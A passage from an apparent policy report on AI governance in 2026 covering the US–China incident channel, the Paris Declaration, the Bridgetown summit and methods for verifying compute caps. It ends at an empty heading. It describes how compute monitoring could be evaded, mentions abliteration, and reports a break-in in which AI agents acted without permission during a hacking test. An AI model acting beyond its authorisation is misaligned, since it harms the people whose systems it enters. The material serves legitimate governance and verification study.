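The incident channel matches a clause in a 2023 text more closely than any other measure in this period. Article VIII of Miotti's treaty included a hotline between leaders, and MIRI had recommended secure channels between the two countries as an early step. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that people discussing the new channel compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, so officials had a famous precedent and did not need to get the idea from an AI treaty.

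The channel is much less developed than the warning system that states adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, which had permanent contact points, a list of facts to report and at least a loose test for when to send a warning. In mid-November EconoTimes reported that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the AI channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria one government might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

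In October the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 said in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in the November AI dialogue?") that the policy window had opened and both sides were willing to cooperate. The writer, who had spoken to people involved on both sides, suggested that the two governments first agree what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information. The writer also proposed consequences for a government that failed to report, which would make the reporting channel stricter than the 1986 convention. This was commentary, not an agreed agenda, although its account of the plan for November drew on someone connected with the Chinese negotiating team.

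### Whether the November talks took place

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods and a direct way to alert the other government to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The newspaper reported that the dialogue would take place in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to attend a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for it.

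Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against security risks and wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". The account does not mention a round of the dialogue or any progress on the incident channel. On 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month.

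It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place. Officials may have held it quietly around the summit, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it. Replacing it would be a setback for the channel, because technical staff need to work out the reporting rules, and that takes longer than a meeting between presidents allows.

Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions only Xi's general wish for human control. Such an agreement would address a different problem from most of the 2023 proposals. Miotti's treaty covered military AI, but it would have limited the systems that armed forces could possess, while this agreement would concern how they use them.

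Trump continued to oppose wider rules, saying at the same summit that the United States was against global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His government apparently considered opening a line of communication with Beijing compatible with rejecting a world regulator.

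American export controls on chips were the only binding measure that resembled part of a 2023 proposal. On 16 November the Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access further, including access through overseas data centres that rent out computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted similar controls on countries that stayed outside a moratorium. Unlike the American controls, Belfield's later plan would have let a country regain access by regulating frontier AI properly.

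### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, heads of state and government and company chiefs met in Paris and signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The Dutch government's list of signatories, published the next day, has nine countries and nine companies. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Google or Meta. The Next Web called the text the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and reported six countries and ten companies.

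Five of the nine countries had also signed the September call. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not, so most of the large democracies with an AI industry had now signed at least one of the two texts. The United States, China and India signed neither.

| Text | Date of the count | Countries | Other signatories | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 | European Union | Both |
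| September call, Finnish list | 21 September 2026 | 20 | European Commission | Neither |
| September call, as Stanciuc counted | 22 September 2026 | 21 | European Commission | Neither |
| Paris Declaration, Dutch list | 10 November 2026 | 9 | 9 companies | Neither |

Support was narrower in 2026 than at Bletchley, but the signatories' promises were more specific. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training or internal use.

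The shutdown promise repeats a demand from the IDAIS statement of October 2023 and is close to the emergency plans in Miotti's treaty. However, the treaty would have required governments to be able to halt dangerous development and to test their plans regularly, while the Paris promise leaves the shutdown to the company. The words "within their control" also exclude open-weight models that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but did not agree on how to prevent it.

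Several other provisions resemble Miotti's Article VIII. Policymakers committed to offering whistleblowers secure channels they could use without fear of retaliation. Governments and companies committed to sharing information and building early warning systems. They saw value in a common way to classify incidents and in timely reports of serious cyberattacks, loss of control and earlier signs of serious harm. Miotti had made reporting a duty, but they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

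Other promises have similar loopholes. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country without such standards. The text specifies no inspections, deadlines or penalties, and nothing in it makes it a treaty.

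The company signatures nevertheless set the declaration apart from most of the 2023 proposals, which would have bound developers through their governments. The declaration roughly follows the order that OpenAI's founders had suggested, in which companies act voluntarily before countries adopt rules. It also let two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, make promises that their government had not made. These promises are not legally binding, but outsiders can now compare each company's conduct with a text it has signed.

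### Barbados and the one-year goal

Countries without leading AI companies had more influence over a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which ended on 23 November. Participants issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's ability to build and use AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power.

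The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed would have offered countries finished systems. The Bridgetown plan would share chips instead, which gives countries more freedom to train or run their own models. The plan could also conflict with some of the later drafts. MIRI's agreement, for example, would require inspectors to monitor any regional pool of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, though participants also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

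At the end of the summit, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to back it with credible, independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) described the aim as a framework that included all countries. Guterres also wanted greater openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that governments could learn from one another. Near misses are a useful addition to Miotti's draft, which covered evidence of dangerous development, because a company might not recognise a test that almost went wrong as such evidence.

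The following day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He wanted them to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to reach that agreement. He also compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where people came to trust the technology because governments held its makers to account.

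In 2023 Guterres favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA. By November 2026 he was asking for a framework with independent oversight, which might include an agency. He cannot impose either, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to pursue the deadline.

A year would be fast for a new treaty on a disputed subject, but slower than the five months states took to agree on the Chernobyl conventions. Almost five months after the July break-in, governments had a goal for the following November but had not agreed on a text.

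### The outcomes compared with the 2023 proposals

| Outcome in 2026 | 2023 function that it repeats | Does it bind anyone? | Earlier text or model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Standards and verification, as in Ho and colleagues; oversight above a threshold, as in OpenAI's agency | No | No specific text |
| Singapore's proposal | Agency like the IAEA | No, it was an idea in a speech | IAEA, International Telecommunication Union |
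| US–China incident channel | Hotline in Miotti's treaty | A political agreement without public operating rules | None in the Chinese announcement |
| Paris Declaration | Shutdown procedures from IDAIS; incident reports and whistleblower protection from Miotti | No, the promises are voluntary | Hiroshima process, Seoul commitments, September call |
| Bridgetown call | Wider access to AI, as in Ho and colleagues | No, it asks for investment | None reported |
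| Guterres's framework | Common evaluation and independent oversight | No, member states would have to adopt it | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
| American chip restrictions | Export controls from MAGIC and the certification scheme | Yes, under American law | None reported |

Governments left out the parts of the 2023 proposals that would have constrained the leading developers most: a compute cap, a single laboratory, a moratorium and a safety certification requirement for trade. They made more progress on the hotline and the duties to report incidents, which is consistent with what happened after Chernobyl, but they had not agreed on the operating details of either.

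### Did officials use an earlier draft?

The resemblances in the table do not show that anyone worked from a 2023 text, because officials and researchers were drawing on the same few precedents. Guterres and OpenAI's founders cited the IAEA in 2023, and Balakrishnan cited it in 2026, but he could have got the example elsewhere. A hotline is an equally obvious response to the fear that two nuclear powers might misunderstand each other.

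Better evidence would be a citation, a negotiating record that shows delegates editing the earlier draft, or an unusual detail that two groups would be unlikely to choose independently. The Chernobyl conventions provide such evidence because they reuse some of the IAEA guidelines almost word for word. Miotti's threshold of 10^24 FLOP or the certification scheme's figure of 1,000 chips would have been a strong sign of borrowing, but neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration contains any number of this sort.

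The 2023 proposals may have influenced governments without being cited, because diplomats seldom credit private papers and often keep negotiating records confidential for years. Kingdon's idea of softening also suggests that a proposal can influence officials long after they have forgotten who wrote it. Phrases such as "capability thresholds" and "enable verification" may have reached the September call this way. But such influence saves little time after a crisis, and the 2026 texts contain hardly any clauses that a treaty lawyer could use.

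In the documents, officials did reuse what governments had already set up. The Paris signatories cited the Hiroshima process, which produced the G7's code of conduct in 2023, and the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. They also gave a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This is the new name for the network of AI safety institutes that grew out of Bletchley, and Belfield wanted to build his agency on that network. Guterres relied on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

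## How soon after a shock could compliance be checked?

Inspectors could probably visit the largest data centres within weeks of an agreement and count most declared chips within a year. Checking what the chips were doing would take longer, because the most reliable methods depend on equipment that nobody has finished developing. Small hidden sites would be the hardest to find, and they matter a great deal under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, which a few hundred chips can exceed within weeks.

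Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure monitored chips do nothing forbidden. They expect finding existing chips to become impossible first, as dangerous models come to need less compute.

### Registers, inspections and satellites

A chip register records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Owners report their chips, and inspectors visit a random sample of data centres to compare serial numbers with the register. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved a chip between visits. The IAEA's safeguards for nuclear material work in much the same way. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), they rest on accounting for all the nuclear material in a country, backed by seals, cameras and inspections.

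*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up a register and verify chip counts in less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now. While governments recruited inspectors, auditors could direct video tours of data centres from abroad, a technique that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists as relatively established.

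A register contains only what owners report, but sales records can reveal some of what they leave out. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

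New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip before it left the factory, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

Satellites can reveal large undeclared sites, mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or big chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

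A thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, can still pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in just under twelve days, and a hundred can do so in about four months. A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the cap many times a year.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

A power meter shows roughly how hard a data centre is working and can help distinguish training from answering users' questions, because the two produce different patterns of power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used power and other measurements to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. A government could disguise training as ordinary use by making it 20 per cent slower. One remedy is to let inspectors see the code briefly while they record the power pattern of an approved job. They can then watch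 for departures from that pattern without seeing the code again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this method is less than two years away.

Inspectors could also add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the chips could have done. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP is 4 per cent of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent of the month's work to rule one out. At 10^26 FLOP the task is much easier, since a forbidden run would occupy the whole site for almost four months. A low cap therefore leaves little room for error, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, judge that external sensors are best suited to rules that tolerate fairly large errors.

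Inspectors could confirm that a declared training run happened by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose one copy at random, train it on the declared data to the point where the next copy was saved, and compare the result with that next copy. They would need a computing centre that both governments trusted to keep the model secret and to run without hidden flaws, and building that trust could take years.

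A simpler method is to restrict the connections between chips. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal links and an outside link that is fast enough to send text to users but too slow to share training updates. Inspectors could check the wiring and leave cameras behind, without access to any code. The equipment already exists. However, 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about 90 days, so a cap at that level would require much smaller groups.

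*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how a developer had used the chips, but they would still have to determine whether that use complied with the agreement.

Chips could also report their own activity. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Putting a small monitoring processor beside each chip in a tamper-proof case would be more secure and would take one to three years. New chips with built-in secure meters would take two to five years by one estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a longer estimate of five and a half to eight years, made up of 18 months to four years of development and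 four more years before enough data centres had the chips.

Location checks need less new hardware. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key that identifies each chip, since anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

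Replacing hardware becomes very expensive if governments discover a flaw late. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on the add-on monitoring devices.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Inspectors could question staff separately, within limits agreed in advance, and look for inconsistencies in their answers. A whistleblower programme would give employees regular private contact with inspectors and perhaps a reward for reporting a violation.

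These methods need no new technology and can expose a hidden site of any size, or an attempt to tamper with the monitoring equipment. But Baker and colleagues could not say how reliable the methods would be, because a government could use a small group of loyal people and watch them closely. As AI systems take over more research, a secret project will also need fewer people who could reveal it.

### A cap agreed one month after a shock

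Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10^24 FLOP one month after a shock and apply it immediately. That is far faster than states agreed on the Chernobyl conventions. The table counts time from the day of the agreement and assumes that both governments admit inspectors and have made no special preparations. A published estimate supports each timing marked "sourced", while those marked "assumed" are guesses. Unless the table names another source, the estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

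| Time since agreement | What the parties could check | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts, by satellite | Sourced: the method works now, according to Koopmanschap and Barten |
| One month | A few of the largest data centres, in person or by video | Assumed, though the methods exist |
| One month | Whether the chips at those sites are switched off | Assumed |
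| One month | First tips and staff interviews | Assumed; Baker and colleagues say only that little preparation is needed |
| One year | Declared chips, through a register and sample counts | Sourced: less than a year |
| One year | New chips leaving the main factories | Assumed |
| One year | Slow outside links at the largest sites | Assumed, though the equipment exists |
| One year | Chips entering or leaving the largest sites | Partly sourced: less than two years for joint monitoring of the gates, so early coverage of the largest sites is assumed |
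| Three years | Power patterns of approved jobs | Sourced: less than two years to develop, then months or years to make the sensors |
| Three years | Reports from monitoring processors added to existing chips | Sourced: one to three years |
| Three years | Chip locations, from response times | Sourced: two to four years, so perhaps only partly ready |
| Three years | Built-in meters on most chips | Sourced as unlikely: five and a half to eight years, from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

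For the first few months after a shock, the only strong assurance about a chip's use would be that it was switched off. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats switching chips off as a last resort because it would sacrifice the economic value of running existing models. Governments might accept a shutdown for a few weeks after a serious accident, but businesses that depended on AI would soon press them to end it.

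The lead times are uncertain. Most were estimated in November 2024 and count from the start of serious work, so research since then may have shortened some of them. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of a secure on-chip meter in April 2026.

Monitoring new chips and letting the old ones become obsolete would not be enough to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, chips made before the agreement would provide less than 3 per cent of it after three years. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They are right under this cap, since a thousand old chips could still break it.

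### Hidden sites and small clusters

Electricity companies may be able to find sites that satellites miss. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave undeclared. With cooling, such a cluster constantly draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. If it had its own meter, the electricity company could usually spot it, because few businesses use that much power around the clock. British Columbia's main power company used a similar approach against cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Their sites drew an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and the company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

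A careful violator would put the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes the business would need to use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites in the United States. The number of inspections depends on the size of the forbidden run.

| Forbidden run, spread over two years | Hidden 16-chip clusters needed | Random inspections a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
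|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 130 | About 2,600 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | About 91,000 |

The first two rows are Parshall's, and the third applies the same method to the 2023 cap. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so a similar effort would probably catch someone building a very large model in secret but miss someone who only slightly exceeded 10^24 FLOP. The figures also assume that an inspector always recognises a cluster on arrival.

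Grid monitoring works best when a government searches its own territory. A foreign inspector would have to trust meter readings supplied by the government under suspicion. Parshall also did not examine sites that generate their own power off the grid.

A government with more money could build a hidden data centre underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough to train leading models. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience with such construction, so hiring one would create more potential whistleblowers. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

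### Commercial and military secrets

An inspector with enough access to check a training run might also be able to steal the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Chatham House, a think tank, judged that China could not accept such access, though this is not an official Chinese position. American companies would have similar reasons to refuse.

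Several methods avoid this objection. Inspectors can count chips, check wiring and watch the gates without seeing any weights. For closer checks, Baker and colleagues suggest sensors built to a shared, public design that both governments can examine. The results would go to a secure computing centre where one government controlled the machines and the other controlled what information left the building. Inspectors might learn only whether a declaration was true.

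Military sites would be harder to check. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips there. Even a government with no secret AI project would have to let its rival confirm this, and it might consider an inspection more dangerous than remaining under suspicion. If the agreement exempted military sites, neither side could check the places that worried it most.

Some promises would be impossible to verify even with full access. Barnett points out that a government could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copies remained. This is another weakness of Miotti's ban on possessing models above the limit.

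### What IAEA inspectors found and missed

A government can pass inspections while breaking the rules, as Iraq did in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at the same complex they were visiting. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. Inspectors checking AI data centres could likewise count every chip in a declared hall and miss an undeclared cluster next door.

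Inspectors did better in North Korea, where samples taken soon after they began work in 1992 showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. This gave other governments an early warning, but the inspectors could not force North Korea to give them access. When the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. It announced the following month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

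The IAEA has often depended on outsiders for its first evidence. Whistleblowers provided it in the Iranian case that Wasil describes, and national intelligence agencies did in other cases, according to Baker and colleagues. In 1997, after the Iraqi case, the agency's members approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each country decides whether to accept it.

This record suggests that inspectors are good at checking declared activity but need outside help to find what a government has hidden. Inspectors of AI would probably need that help more. Nuclear work leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, and the North Korean case depended on such evidence. A chip carries no comparable trace of the models it has trained, so if monitoring began a year late, inspectors would have little chance of reconstructing what happened in the meantime.

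The IAEA also took a long time to develop its methods. It had been operating for more than a decade when states settled its standard inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the early 1970s. Access can be faster once the rules exist. The OPCW, for example, can start a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice.

### Which preparations cannot wait

Governments could leave satellite searches, first declarations, staff interviews and visits to the largest data centres until after a crisis, because these mostly need political permission, which a crisis might bring. Writing the inspection rules and training a small team beforehand would still help, because both are inexpensive and would otherwise take up the first few months.

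Work on the technical equipment has to start before the shock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists monitoring processors, a mutually trusted computing centre and strong protection for model weights among the measures that need an early start. Engineers have to design these systems, and then hostile experts must try to break them. Extra money after a shock could speed up manufacturing, but it could not make rival governments trust a device that neither had tested.

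Chip tracking should also begin before a crisis, even though a register takes less than a year to set up. Inspectors may later have to find every chip sold without a record, and Barnett thinks it is much harder to regain control of chips once they are widespread than to reverse a government's refusal to admit inspectors. The paper that lists the early measures also advises governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, which would be difficult to undo once the chips were in use.

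Some of this work could start without a treaty. The United States already restricts chip exports and needs to know whether buyers have moved the chips elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using these controls to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. Location checks would be a sensible first step because they are cheap and reveal nothing about the model a chip is running. But a system run only by American officials would not satisfy China, so the two governments would still have to test a version together before either could rely on it in a crisis.

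## What would a future window need that 2023 lacked?

A future window would most need a government willing to sponsor a treaty text and a forum with authority to negotiate it. Neither existed in 2023 or had appeared by early December 2026. The 2023 window also lacked a visible harm, which a later shock would bring. But governments would need to train inspectors and pass laws before the shock, because if they start afterwards, attention may move on before they finish.

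The table compares the two windows with an imagined later shock, serious enough to kill people or cause large economic losses.

| Condition | 2023 | Autumn 2026 | After a serious later shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete harm | Absent: warnings only | Partly present: break-ins, but no known deaths or large losses | Present |
| An agreed account of its cause | Absent: no event to explain | Partly present: the facts were fairly clear, but leaders disagreed about the danger | Uncertain: depends on who investigates |
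| Harm to both the United States and China | Absent | Absent, though both acknowledged shared risks | Depends on the type of shock |
| A government sponsoring a treaty text | Absent | Absent: governments sponsored ideas and declarations | Possible within weeks if a government already has a draft |
| A forum with a mandate to negotiate | Absent | Absent: the new UN bodies assess and discuss | Possible within weeks, but perhaps without the United States |
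| National laws that could carry out a treaty | Mostly absent | Partly present: EU rules, American export controls | Mostly the laws that existed before |
| Skilled staff | Mostly absent | Partly present: testing institutes, but few inspectors | Only people with earlier training |

### Harm, cause and shared risk

In 2023 the warnings came from eminent people, but ministers had no incident to point to. By autumn 2026 they had two, the break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion into an Australian health database. Attention had also grown. At the General Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). However, most voters would not have noticed either incident in their own lives, so governments could respond with declarations and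 face little pressure to do more.

The facts of the July break-in were unusually clear. OpenAI acknowledged it, METR investigated, and the UN's scientific panel published its own description. But leaders drew different conclusions about AI in general. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control. The break-in partly fits both views, since the agents acted without permission but during a test of their hacking skills.

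After a later shock, governments might not even agree on the facts, because the company responsible would hold most of the records. OpenAI let METR examine its agents' behaviour, but another company might refuse, and the Chinese government might not trust an American investigator anyway. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend arranging joint investigations in advance and cite a 2024 case in which Britain and the EU together blamed Russia for cyberattacks. Britain and the EU, however, were allies with a common opponent. A joint American and Chinese finding would be more persuasive, but the two governments would first have to agree on who could see the records.

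Neither of the known victims in 2026 was Chinese, but the US and Chinese governments still acknowledged some common danger. Bessent said their dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, so it is hard to tell what the guardrails would cover. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

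The Chernobyl conventions suggest that shared harm matters less for agreeing on a duty to warn than it would for agreeing on a cap on training. A country that had escaped the harm might see the cap mainly as a threat to its own industry, or see the crisis as a chance to get ahead.

### A sponsor and a mandate

Anyone can write a treaty, but a government has to bring it to an international negotiation. Australia did this after Chernobyl, and France did it for the convention on terrorist financing. No government sponsored Miotti's text in 2023. In 2026 Finland, Norway and Singapore endorsed ideas without offering any treaty clauses.

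A sponsor does not need a large AI industry. Mauritius and Micronesia made the first proposal to control HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, years before the large economies agreed. The sponsor's main work is to have its own lawyers revise the draft, collect other governments' objections and keep submitting new versions. Other countries also have to be willing to follow it.

A UN vote in November 2026 showed how much a proposal's sponsor can matter. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and addressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States, the EU and Britain objected, and Norway and Japan voted against. Some of the objections concerned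 procedure or wording, so Russia's sponsorship was not the only problem. Still, a text this mild might have passed easily with a different sponsor and more consultation.

Britain is one possible sponsor. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, argued that Britain was uniquely placed to lead on prohibiting superintelligence because it had held the first AI safety summit. Burnham's government wants a global agreement but has rejected a ban, so it is a more plausible sponsor for a conditional treaty or a convention on reporting incidents than for a ban. Singapore has already suggested a framework convention but would need to draft it. Wilkinson and colleagues count both countries among the middle powers that could offer neutral venues or decisive votes.

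The sponsor then needs a mandate, a decision by states that authorises a particular group to negotiate on a particular subject. The IAEA's Board gave such a mandate 25 days after the Chernobyl explosion. No comparable body existed for AI in 2023. The UN now has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, but states gave them no power to negotiate and will not review their roles until 2027 or 2028.

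Governments do not have to wait for that review. Oweke, the former Kenyan adviser, told Stokel-Walker that any member state can introduce a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, as the United States and China have done on AI. A majority could therefore set up a negotiating committee within weeks of a shock. Its mandate might begin with the safety measures, testing regime and basic oversight requirements that Guterres suggested in November (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

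Such a negotiation can succeed even after a divided vote. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a cybercrime treaty that Russia had proposed. The United States and EU members opposed the decision but joined the talks, and the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote in December 2024. But this took five years, and the subject did not threaten the strategy of any leading American company.

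American consent would be much harder to obtain for AI. At the Security Council in September, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. China also has its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries (Mills 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). After a shock, rival forums might start separate negotiations, neither of which includes both leading powers.

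### Laws and staff

A treaty binds governments, which then need legal power over the companies on their territory. Suppose a treaty requires each party to halt any training run that shows a specified danger sign. A president without the legal power to stop a private company's run would have to ask the legislature for that power or interpret an older law broadly. Few countries had such a power in 2023, when the EU was still negotiating its AI Act.

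*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that after Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of its Mythos model, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic had to disable both. Older laws therefore let the government take a model out of use quickly when it saw a security threat, but this power covered access to models, not training.

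The administration has preferred voluntary measures for testing and development. It created voluntary reviews of models before release, and in September Trump brought together company executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to pass laws in advance granting emergency powers that would take effect automatically under specified conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and open agreed channels to other governments. Courts and legislatures would supervise how officials used these powers. Such laws would be useful even without a treaty, so legislators need not wait for one.

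Skilled staff were scarce in 2023. Britain gave its new safety institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than a major AI company spends in a week. At Anthropic's rate of spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, that sum would last about a day. Governments now have a network of such institutes, and the UN panel has 40 experts, but regulators still depend heavily on what developers choose to show them.

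Poorer countries have even less capacity. Zambia abstained in the November vote because developing countries had no secure funding to take part meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. A government that can't afford to send specialists to a meeting probably can't inspect a data centre. Money might arrive quickly after a shock, but governments would then compete with AI companies for the same small group of experts. Some verification equipment would also take years to develop.

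### A financial failure

Suppose many banks use trading agents from the same two AI providers. A faulty update makes the agents sell the same bonds at once. Banks stop lending to each other, and within two days credit has frozen in New York, London and Shanghai.

Wilkinson and colleagues think economic crises that hit all the major powers offer the best chance of comprehensive rules. Financial regulators already have expertise and authority, and the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to AI. But agreeing on the cause might be harder than in 2008. If Chinese banks use Chinese models, they would suffer only from the panic that followed the original fault, and Beijing could blame American software.

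This crisis would favour incident reporting and the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. Regulators could require banks to buy AI only from providers in certified countries. They could also score AI providers by their importance to the financial system, much as they began doing with banks after 2008. A bank above a set score automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

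If the crisis came from a fault in a small model that banks already used, the compute cap, the MAGIC laboratory and MIRI's halt would probably go unused, because a ban on training larger models would not prevent such a fault. Regulators might not need a treaty, since the G20 created the Financial Stability Board without one.

### An AI-assisted biological attack

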